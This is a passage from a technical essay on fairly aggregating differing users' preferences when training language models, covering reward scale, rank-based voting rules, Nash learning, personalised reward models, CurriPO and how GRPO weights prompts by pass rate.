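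If a user's answers never conflict, their choices don't set a scale for the rewards. Gölz and colleagues note that a reward model has a finite best fit if every response wins at least one comparison against every other. For a user who always chooses A over B, a larger reward difference always fits better, so the difference grows until training ends or regularisation (a penalty on large rewards) stops it. Suppose the user chooses A all ten times, and the developer minimises the negative log-probability of those choices plus half the squared reward difference. The fitted difference is 1.6. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, it is 3.4. It is also 3.4 with the original penalty if the user chooses A all 100 times out of 100, so answering more often makes this user appear to care about twice as much.

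Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a reward model that adapts to each user. The learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which made it harder to train one policy on all of them. The team replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to a randomly drawn alternative, which is a Borda count for a single user. Using these probabilities improved the policies in simulated navigation and object-moving tasks. They limit the effect of scale because they always lie between 0 and 1, but they don't remove it, since doubling a user's rewards still pushes the probabilities further from one half.

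### Ranking a policy among all possible policies

A voting rule would remove the effect of scale completely. In principle, a developer could list every policy, work out how each user would rank them, and count the votes. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the system can face. Alamdari and colleagues avoid listing them by measuring volumes instead:

1. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies add up to 1, and the system must enter each situation as often as it leaves it.
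2. All the lists of frequencies that meet these conditions form a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. Each point in it represents an achievable pattern of behaviour, including random mixtures of actions.
3. A user's average reward is the sum of the frequencies multiplied by that user's rewards. Policies that the user likes equally therefore lie on a flat slice through the solid.
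4. A policy's rank for that user is the share of the solid's volume on the less-liked side of the slice.

If $\mathcal{O}$ is the solid and $J_i(\pi)$ is user $i$'s average reward from policy $\pi$, the rank is

$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi'\in\mathcal{O}:J_i(\pi')\le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

Doubling a user's rewards or adding a constant to them leaves the slices where they are, so the ranks don't change.

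For the easy and the hard user, the solid is a triangle with one answer at each corner. The mixed answer earns 0.80 from the easy user. Policies that earn the same amount from that user lie on a line from the mixed corner to the point on the opposite side where the system gives the short answer 71% of the time and the technical answer 29%. 71% of the triangle's area is on the technical side of this line, so the mixed answer has a rank of 0.71. For the hard user, the corresponding line divides the triangle in half, so the mixed answer has a rank of 0.50.

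| | Short | Mixed | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy user's rank | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Hard user's rank | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sum of ranks | 1.00 | **1.21** | 1.00 |
| Sum of rewards | 1.00 | **1.05** | 0.95 |
| Sum of ranks after doubling the easy user's rewards | 1.00 | **1.21** | 1.00 |
| Sum of rewards after doubling the easy user's rewards | **1.90** | 1.85 | 1.50 |

The sum of ranks is the Borda count for this setting. Approval voting instead counts how many users give a policy a rank of at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.9$, a user approves any policy they like at least as much as 90% of the alternatives, and with $\alpha=1$, only their favourite.

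The proportional veto core protects groups by excluding any policy that a group can block. A group with 60% of the users can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to that policy, and the set makes up slightly more than 40% of the solid's volume. To find a policy that no group can block, the algorithm has each of the $n$ users in turn remove the part of the remaining solid that they like least, up to about $1/n$ of the original volume.

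Quantile fairness applies the maximin idea to ranks. A policy is $q$-quantile fair if every user gives it a rank of at least $q$, and the algorithm looks for the highest possible $q$. In the example, the resulting policy gives the mixed answer 91% of the time and the technical answer 9%, and both users give it a rank of 0.59. When several policies reach the highest $q$, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest sum of rewards. This tie-break depends on reward sizes, unless the developer first rescales every user's rewards to a range from 0 to 1.

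However many users there are and however much they disagree, some policy gives everyone a rank of at least $1/e$, about 37%. The policy at the solid's centre of mass has this property, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. The guarantee can't be improved in general. With many possible responses, users who each object to a different one can't all do better than about 37%. (The paper's proof uses users who each want a different response, but under the paper's own definition they could all reach about 63%.)

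A policy can rank well for a user and still give them a low reward, especially if few responses satisfy them. Suppose there are twenty responses. A specialist wants only response A, while another user is happy with anything except A. A policy that chooses evenly among the responses satisfies the specialist 5% of the time and the other user 95% of the time. But the specialist prefers this policy to 62% of all policies, because most of them rarely give A, while the other user prefers it to only 38%. Quantile fairness therefore counts the specialist as better served, and the policy with the highest $q$ gives A even less often, 3.6% of the time.

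If A were one of only two responses, the same rule would select A half the time. The outcome therefore depends on how many alternatives the developer counts, and a language model can produce endless paraphrases of one answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in pooled reward models, where adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of others. One fix is to give less weight to responses that have many close alternatives, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

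### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector responsible for five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, and the inspector can visit at most one at a time. Each user loses reward when an incident occurs in a warehouse they care about. The researchers multiplied each user's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of users, so with ten users, one user's penalties could be forty times as large as another's.

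In one scenario, five users each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten users cared about random sets of warehouses. The table reports the Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the geometric mean of the users' results, where higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 users | Geometric mean, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Geometric mean, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
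| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness produced the most equal results in both scenarios. With ten users, it had a slightly lower geometric mean than the Borda count, though the difference was within the margin of error. The sum of rewards nearly ignored one user. Approval with $\alpha=1$ ignored almost everybody and gave one user, effectively chosen at random, their ideal policy.

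The random factors were unrelated to need, and both measures rescaled each user's results to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so a sum of raw rewards was bound to score badly. If the user with the largest penalties really had the most to lose, favouring that user might have been right. The researchers didn't test a sum of rewards rescaled to the same range, so the experiment can't show whether ranks work better than simple rescaling.

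Each rule ran in under ten minutes for a system with 243 situations and six actions. Estimating the ranks took up to two hours per simulated case on twenty parallel processes, because Alamdari and colleagues sampled half a million random policies each time. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard when $\alpha$ is above 7/8, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The researchers say that their approach needs further advances to go beyond thousands of users, situations and actions. They didn't test it on a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

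### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning does work with language models. Instead of a score for each response, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance $P$ that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

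Any policy can tie with a copy of itself, so the solution wins at least half of its comparisons with every rival. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that it corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of user, each indifferent except about one pair. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. Each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of users, Nash learning gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy trained on a pooled reward, with no KL penalty, always gives the first. If type 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the pooled policy always gives the second response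 instead, while the Nash policy barely changes.

Nash learning doesn't generally give each group a share of the responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when one response beats every other by majority vote, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives that response. A 51% majority can therefore decide every answer. Indifferent users don't affect the outcome. If they choose at random, training on their choices still leads to the same policy, according to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

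Nash learning can also depend on reward sizes. If the easy and the hard user choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the mixed answer wins 50.6% of comparisons with the short one and 51.2% with the technical one, so the Nash policy always gives the mixed answer. If the easy user's rewards double, that user chooses more consistently, and the short answer beats both others. The result is independent of reward sizes only if people always choose the response they prefer. Then every pair of answers in the example ties at one vote each, so any policy is a solution.

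Its advantage in worst-case average utility also depends on a common scale, because Gölz and colleagues assume in their proof that all users' utilities lie in the same range. Anyone who thinks users' units of utility can't be compared would have to reject that assumption.

To train the policy, Munos and colleagues have it write one response while an opponent writes another. The preference model then estimates the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response. Training reinforces that response if the chance is above one half and weakens it if the chance is below, with a KL penalty as usual. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\mu$:

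$$\pi'(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1-b}\,\mu(y)^{b}$$

The policy plays against itself when $b=0$ and against the starting model when $b=1$. Blending the two means the developer doesn't have to store earlier policies. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the upper bound on the policy's KL distance from the solution is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Nash-MD with $b=0.125$ beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play beat the RLHF policy in 49%, and training against the fixed starting model did so in 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that these results don't establish whether their method or RLHF is better, because the two rely on different learned models. The results also don't measure how well a policy serves people who disagree, because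 they come from a single judge.

### The objection that rankings ignore how much people care

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. In a Borda count, each user gives the three answers 2, 1 and 0 points in order of preference. The easy user's points are 2, 1 and 0 and the hard user's are 0, 1 and 2, so all three answers tie with 2 points each. They would still tie if the easy user found the technical answer unbearable, or hardly cared which answer they got.

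Using only rankings can greatly reduce average utility. When voters report only which options they prefer, the distortion of any voting rule, meaning its worst-case loss of average utility, grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of options. This result, cited by Gölz and colleagues, holds even for rules that choose at random. Bradley–Terry choices avoid this growth because how consistently people choose reveals something about how much they care.

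Ranks based on volume recover part of this information because they take into account random mixtures of answers, which show how close the mixed answer is to each user's favourite. This breaks the tie in favour of the mixed answer. The easy user, for example, would rather have the mixed answer for certain than a 70% chance of the short one and a 30% chance of the technical one. But the developer has to learn these preferences over mixtures. If the developer knows only the order of the three answers, the mixed answer's rank could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even exact ranks don't show whether one user has more at stake than another.

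Defenders of rankings can answer that the sum of rewards doesn't show how strongly users care either, since its units may come from a regularisation penalty or from how carefully people answer. That is a strong argument against trusting the sum, but ranks, like rescaling, can exaggerate weak preferences. Alamdari and colleagues leave out only users who are completely indifferent, so users with weak preferences are still included.

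Rankings prevent people from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of their rewards, but not by misreporting their rankings. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that no reasonable voting rule can rule this out, and Alamdari and colleagues expect a similar result for their method. They think cheating would be difficult when the system infers rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to act in a way that misled it.

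Developers could instead collect more information about how much people care. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a person takes to choose, which can indicate how strong a preference is. Developers would still need to calibrate response times for each user, because a quick answer may only mean that the person reads fast.

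## The view that each user should get a policy of their own

Averages, maximin and rankings are ways to decide who must compromise when several users share a policy. If the system can tell users apart and serve each one separately, nobody has to compromise. In the two-user example, it could give the easy user the short answer and the hard user the technical one. Their rewards would be 0.90 and 0.40, the highest each can get, for a total of 1.30, compared with 1.05 for the best shared answer. No policy gives either user more, so this outcome would be acceptable under all the welfare rules discussed so far, regardless of whose rewards were larger.

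Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the gain as a change in the order of events. Let $q$ be a user's chance of preferring the first of two responses. A system that must choose before it knows who is asking can do no better than the right-hand side below, while a system that chooses afterwards gets the left-hand side:

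$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q,\,1-q)\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[q],\;1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)$$

If 51% of users always prefer the first response and 49% always prefer the second, a single policy that gives everyone the first response satisfies 51% of them, while separate policies can give every user the response they prefer.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves a hypothetical average user who may not exist. On this account, personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making the majority worse off. That holds if each user's policy has its own weights and its own training budget. In practice, developers share both across users, because most people will answer only a few questions about their preferences, far too few to train a reward model from scratch.

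### A hidden vector for each user

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues that served as a baseline for P-GRPO, describes each user by a short list of numbers, the vector $z$. Nobody observes $z$ directly. A neural network called the encoder reads a few comparisons from one user and returns a probability distribution $q$ over $z$, which can be wide when the answers leave the user's tastes unclear. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so one response can earn a high reward from one user and a low reward from another:

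$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(y_1,z)-r(y_2,z)\big)$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{comparisons})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is larger when $z$ helps to predict the user's choices. The second keeps $q$ close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from storing more about a user than the answers support. The policy also takes $z$ as an input, drawn from $p(z)$ during training and supplied by the encoder for a real user. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

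To test the reward model on language, Poddar and colleagues simulated two types of user with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses on separate qualities. One type preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. With Llama-2-7B, a pooled reward model predicted 47% of choices correctly and variational preference learning predicted 76%. With four types and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 53% and 61%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which every type agreed, so the pooled model was unlikely to beat random guessing. Variational preference learning still predicted more accurately than the pooled model when a quarter of a user's sample answers were wrong. In a simulated control task, choosing the most informative questions halved the number that a user had to answer.

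### Why the rewards had to be rescaled

This method gives each user their own behaviour, but all users share one policy network. The differences in reward scale that Poddar and colleagues found therefore give some users more influence than others on the network's weights.

To illustrate the problem, they compare a user whose two options have rewards of 100 and 50 with one whose rewards are 50 and 0, and note that the two are indistinguishable under the Bradley–Terry model. But the difference is 50 in both cases, so these users differ in their zero point and not in their scale. Shifting the zero point leaves the best policy unchanged as long as every episode has the same length. Rewards of 10 and 5 would have been a better contrast with 100 and 50. Under the model, a user with rewards of 10 and 5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time and one with 100 and 50 practically 100% of the time,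 which are too close to tell apart from a few dozen answers.

The remedy, a Borda count for a single user, can be written as

$$\tilde r(y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y,z)-r(y',z)\big)\Big]$$

The table applies this formula to three users who rank the same three options in the same order.

| Raw rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 |
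| 0, 50, 100 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 |

Rescaling removes the tenfold gap between the last two users. The first user, who wavers between the options, still has a smaller spread and so less influence. Rescaling therefore removes differences in scale among people who choose consistently, whose choices give the least information about scale, but keeps much of the difference between consistent and inconsistent people.

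Poddar and colleagues compared this remedy with unscaled rewards and two simpler fixes in a simulated maze, and the remedy had the highest success rate. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean failed badly. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, the mean can be close to zero, which inflates the rewards, or negative, which reverses their order. Dividing by the maximum worked acceptably in the maze and about as well as the remedy in a task where a robot arm moves a box.

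### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a simpler description of a user. They assume that people judge responses by the same set of qualities and differ only in how much each quality matters to them. If $\phi(x,y)$ lists how much of each quality a response has, and $w_h$ lists how much user $h$ values each one, the reward is

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h$$

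During training, the model learns $\phi$ and each rater's weights from many raters' comparisons, so nobody has to name the qualities. For a new user, the developer freezes $\phi$ and fits only that user's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local optima worse than the global one.

The method needs raters who differ, and a theorem in the paper gives an idea of how many. Suppose $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs. Let $V_{\text{within}}$ be how much a model's error varies between one person's answers and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much its average error varies between people. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's error on the training data differs from its error on the whole population by at most

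$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With variances of 0.05 and 0.01 and a confidence level of 95%, the limit is 0.048 for 100 raters who make ten comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042, whereas 1,000 raters with one comparison each would lower it to 0.022. The formula covers only how misleading a given model's measured error can be. Taken literally, it implies asking each rater a single question, but one answer reveals almost nothing about that rater's own weights. In practice, it is better to recruit more raters before asking the existing ones more questions.

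For their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities, such as length or the number of adverbs. They trained a small Gemma model on about 61,000 comparisons and tested it on 500 new raters. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons didn't improve it, so the features have to be learned from data that distinguish between raters. Two large language models from 2024, given the ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. The invented raters suited the method because each one chose by adding up a fixed list of qualities.

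When Barreto and colleagues ran a similar test with four user types from the UltraFeedback data, reward features scored 61.6%, about the same as the 61.5% for variational preference learning. A test closer to real opinion used public reward models trained on human judgements in place of users. After 50 comparisons from each of these models, reward features matched or beat the unadapted model in most cases.

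A personal reward model can also steer a language model without further training. The developer samples several responses from the general model and shows the user the one that the user's reward model scores highest. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt, and the advantage over an unadapted reward model grew with the number of responses. The method takes little compute, but it can only choose among responses that the general model already writes. If one response in ten would satisfy a user, 40 samples have a 98% chance of containing a suitable one. The chance falls to 33% if one in a hundred would, and to 4% if one in a thousand would.

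### Inferring a reward function without retraining

The newest of these methods skips even the logistic regression. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, from May 2026, trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a person's next comparison from past ones included in its input, so the transformer's weights don't change for a new user.

The paper first proves that a simplified transformer's predictions stay wrong for some new users, however many of their comparisons it receives. The transformer codes each of a person's choices as $+1$ or $-1$, multiplies it by the difference between the two responses' features, and averages the results to summarise that person. When the rewards of two responses differ by $d$, the average choice between them is $\tanh(d/2)$. This is 0.46 for a difference of 1 and 0.96 for a difference of 4, so a preference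 four times as strong produces a signal only about twice as large. The transformer applies the same linear correction to everyone, which can't undo this curve for every possible person.

The paper concludes that binary choices are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unseen people, but its proof supports a narrower claim. Under the Bradley–Terry model, logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough binary choices if the features are known and vary enough. The obstacle is the fixed linear correction, and a network that could apply a nonlinear correction might avoid it.

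The proposed solution is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so people choose faster when they care more. If $\bar z$ is the average choice and $\bar t$ the average time, the model implies

$$d=\frac{\bar z}{2\,\bar t}$$

For differences of 1 and 4, the average times are 0.231 and 0.121, and the formula returns 1 and 4 exactly. The estimates for slow readers are still too small, but this matters less when users aren't compared with each other.

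On synthetic data, a GPT-2 model without response times predicted 92.5% of choices by people like those in its training data and 69.4% of choices by people unlike them. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. On data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, accuracy after 16 examples from unfamiliar participants was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The benefit may be smaller for text, because reading two long answers takes time whatever the reader prefers. The theoretical guarantee also relies on averaging choices and times over several people who share one reward function, so it doesn't cover a single user with unusual tastes who answers each question once.

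### Why an accurate reward model may not be enough

Even if these methods gave every user an exact reward model, they could still serve some users better than others. A policy has to learn from each reward model, and some policies must change more than others during training to satisfy their users.

The KL penalty alone can cause this. Suppose the starting model gives the short answer 60% of the time, the mixed answer 39% and the technical answer 1%. The developer trains a separate policy for each of the two users, with exact rewards and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The easy user's policy gets an average reward of 0.88, just below the ceiling of 0.90. The hard user's policy gives the technical answer only 8% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.23, far below the ceiling of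 0.40. The scale of the rewards matters here too. If the hard user's fitted rewards were twice as large, perhaps because this user answers more consistently, the technical answer's share would rise to 32%.

In *To Go Far, Go Together* (August 2026), Kim and Choi make a broader version of this argument. They claim that users whose reward models are hard to optimise can become a new underserved group, even when those models are accurate. They draw on Razin and colleagues (2025), who showed that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still provide an almost flat training signal.

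A small example shows how both can be true. Two reward models rank response A above B and B above C. The first gives them rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second 1, 0.01 and 0. The current policy gives B and C about half the time each, and A once in a thousand tries. Both models are 100% accurate on pairs. Under the first, the policy quickly learns to prefer B to C. Under the second, the expected push towards B is about sixty times weaker, and 98% of batches of 16 samples contain no A at all. The rewards in those batches all lie between 0 and 0.01, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from, although a much better response exists. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the training signal also depends on how far apart they are for the responses the policy currently gives.

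### How CurriPO uses easy users to reach hard ones

The remedy from Kim and Choi, called CurriPO, relies on the variety of users that makes alignment difficult in the first place. A policy trained for an easy user may be a good starting point for a slightly harder one. The method begins with a reward model for each user and one starting policy, then repeats these steps:

1. It probes every policy saved so far by running each one briefly and scoring its behaviour with every user's reward model. Each score is a percentile, which records how the behaviour ranks against a fixed pool of recorded behaviour. A user's coverage is the best percentile that any saved policy reaches for them.
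2. It sets aside users whose coverage is below 0.6, because no saved policy is close enough to what they want. From the rest it picks the user with the lowest coverage.
3. It takes the saved policy that serves this user best and trains it further on the user's reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from that policy.
4. It saves the result and keeps all the earlier policies. A user's reward model can have another turn if a later policy offers a better start, up to a fixed limit.

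Training stops when every user's coverage reaches 0.9 or the budget runs out. Each user then gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

If three users have coverage of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, the method trains for the second. The new policy might raise the third user's coverage to 0.65, which would be high enough for the method to train for that user in the next round. Step 2 resembles maximin with a lower cut-off, but it uses percentiles, so it doesn't need a common reward scale. The limit on repeat turns also keeps the method from training only for a user with a low ceiling, as MaxMin-RLHF can.

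Kim and Choi tested the method on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah runs on two legs, and Hopper jumps on one. Each scripted user had a target, such as a speed or a combination of speed and height, and the user's satisfaction fell from 1 towards 0 as the robot's motion departed from that target. The table compares CurriPO with ordinary training, which starts from scratch for each user. The users' feedback in these results contains no noise.

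| Task and number of users | Average, ordinary | Average, CurriPO | Worst-served user, ordinary | Worst-served user, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah speed, 12 | 0.341 | 0.514 | 0.018 | 0.348 |
| HalfCheetah speed and energy, 12 | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.010 | 0.212 |
| Hopper speed, 12 | 0.250 | 0.355 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Hopper speed and height, 12 | 0.175 | 0.328 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| HalfCheetah speed, 100 | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.235 |
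| Hopper speed and height, 100 | 0.142 | 0.280 | 0.011 | 0.077 |

Ordinary training left at least one user with a score near zero in every task. CurriPO helped these users most in the HalfCheetah tasks. On Hopper with speed and height, with 12 users, its worst-served user scored only 0.037, compared with 0.062 for a rival method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. CurriPO had the best result for the worst-served user in the other 15 of 16 comparisons. With noisy feedback, it kept the highest average score in every task, though its lead on HalfCheetah speed with 12 users shrank, with averages of 0.386 and 0.311.

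More training alone wasn't enough to satisfy the hardest users. For a user with a target speed of 5, satisfaction under ordinary training stayed at 0.001 even when Kim and Choi raised that user's budget to 3.2 million simulation steps, while CurriPO reached 0.445. When they kept the same intermediate users but shuffled their order, satisfaction fell to 0.128, so the gradual progression matters as well as the earlier training on other users. Letting users choose among all the policies produced by ordinary training raised average satisfaction for HalfCheetah speed only from 0.341 to 0.364.

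CurriPO was also faster than ordinary training, taking 1.1 hours instead of 2.6 for 12 users and 1.6 hours instead of 22 for 100. It was limited to 9.6 million steps in total, while ordinary training used 1.2 million for each user. CurriPO trained in stages of 400,000 steps, so it could produce at most 24 new policies. The 100 users therefore chose from at most 25, including the starting policy, and some had to share.

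The experiments don't fully establish whether the reward models were hard to optimise or were inaccurate on the behaviour that matters for training. Each model predicted at least 90% of noise-free choices correctly, but those choices involved recorded behaviour, which may differ from what an untrained robot does. Training directly on the users' true satisfaction would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run. The recorded behaviour came from robots trained in the ordinary way with hand-written speed rewards. If those robots reached their target speeds, fast running is hard to learn only under some rewards, and users who want it have a low reward level but a high maximum reward.

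Scripted users can't show how many real people are in this position. They also made it easy to progress from easier users to harder ones, because Kim and Choi drew target speeds evenly from a range, so there was usually a user slightly harder to serve than the last. Real tastes may form separate clusters with nobody in between. Kim and Choi also left out combinations of speed and energy that the robot could hardly achieve, but some real people may want things that no system can do. The robots started from random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with most of the skills it needs. Kim and Choi leave language models and real users to future work.

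### Objections to personalisation

Personal policies need personal data, and storing and running them costs money. Gârbacea replies that small add-on modules can hold what is specific to each user, and cites a system that serves thousands of these modules from a single graphics processor. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. These replies address the average cost, but some users need to provide more data than others, because methods that learn from a few of a user's comparisons rely on other people's data for the rest. If a user cares about a quality that no rater in the training data cared about, the shared features may not include it, and then no weighting of those features can express the user's preference.

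Another worry is that a system fitted to a person's present tastes will stop showing them anything else. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk and suggests that developers maximise satisfaction subject to a minimum level of diversity, though this is still only a proposal. Many people don't want to see only what they already like, and a system could learn that preference too. Shared models can also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is evidence against giving everyone the same policy, but it doesn't show that personal policies would do better.

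Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. If each user's system behaves differently, regulators have a harder time auditing the systems, and people lose a common standard for what counts as accurate or safe. Gârbacea would let systems adapt freely in style, length and technical level, require safeguards on topics that involve values, and keep facts and safety rules the same for all users. A menu of 25 policies would be easier to audit than a million separate ones.

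This compromise limits how far personal policies can replace the other views. Users may disagree about the shared rules themselves, such as how much detail to give about dangerous drug doses, and the developer has to weigh their preferences against each other. The developer also needs a default policy that suits new users, whose tastes are unknown until they answer some questions.

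## Does rescaling rewards help users who are hard to satisfy?

Users who share one network compete for influence over its weights, even if each user gets different answers. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO gives too little weight to groups with very high or very low pass rates, and that P-GRPO corrects this by comparing each reward with the group's past rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this claim can be checked exactly.

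GRPO already removes some differences in how users score responses. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or doubling them all, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A strict rater and a generous one who differ only in this way therefore have the same influence. With two responses per prompt, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. Any remaining disadvantage for hard-to-satisfy users must come from how GRPO weights prompts with different pass rates.

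### Advantages at three pass rates

Take three users with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If GRPO samples many responses to a prompt with pass rate $p$, their rewards have a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
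|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a pass | +0.33 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| Advantage of a failure | −3.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage, but the average advantage is smaller for the users who are easy or hard to satisfy than for the one in between.

Researchers who train models on mathematics problems have drawn opposite conclusions about this weighting. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GRPO neglects very easy and very hard problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that GRPO favours them. The usual fix for this overweighting is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

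### One update, two weights

Both conclusions are correct, because they describe the same update in different units. Let $s$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make that response more likely. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $s$ over the responses that passed, and $\bar s_-$ the average over those that failed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ responses pass, GRPO's update is exactly

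$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sampled rewards. The proof needs only the two advantages. Passing responses contribute $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$ times $\bar s_+$, and failing ones contribute $-k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$ times $\bar s_-$. Since $k(G-k)/G^2=\sigma^2$, the multiplier on $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO does not divide by $\sigma$, so its multiplier is $\sigma^2$.

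The difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is the contrast between right and wrong responses. For large samples, GRPO multiplies it by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three users, which is why Li and colleagues say that it neglects the extremes. (They describe Dr. GRPO's weights as less uneven. But the hard user's weight is 36% of the middling user's under Dr. GRPO, compared with 60% under GRPO.)

The other description measures how much training values an increase in the pass rate. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so $s$ averages zero over all its responses, and it follows that

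$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the pass rate. Substituting this into the update turns GRPO's expected step into $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and Dr. GRPO's into $\nabla p$. GRPO's weights on the pass rate are therefore 3.3, 2.0 and 3.3, and Dr. GRPO's are all 1. *What Broke & Why* follows this description when it says that GRPO favours the extremes. Its claim that the extremes get larger advantages is true only in comparison with training that skips the division, since the average advantages in the table are smaller there.

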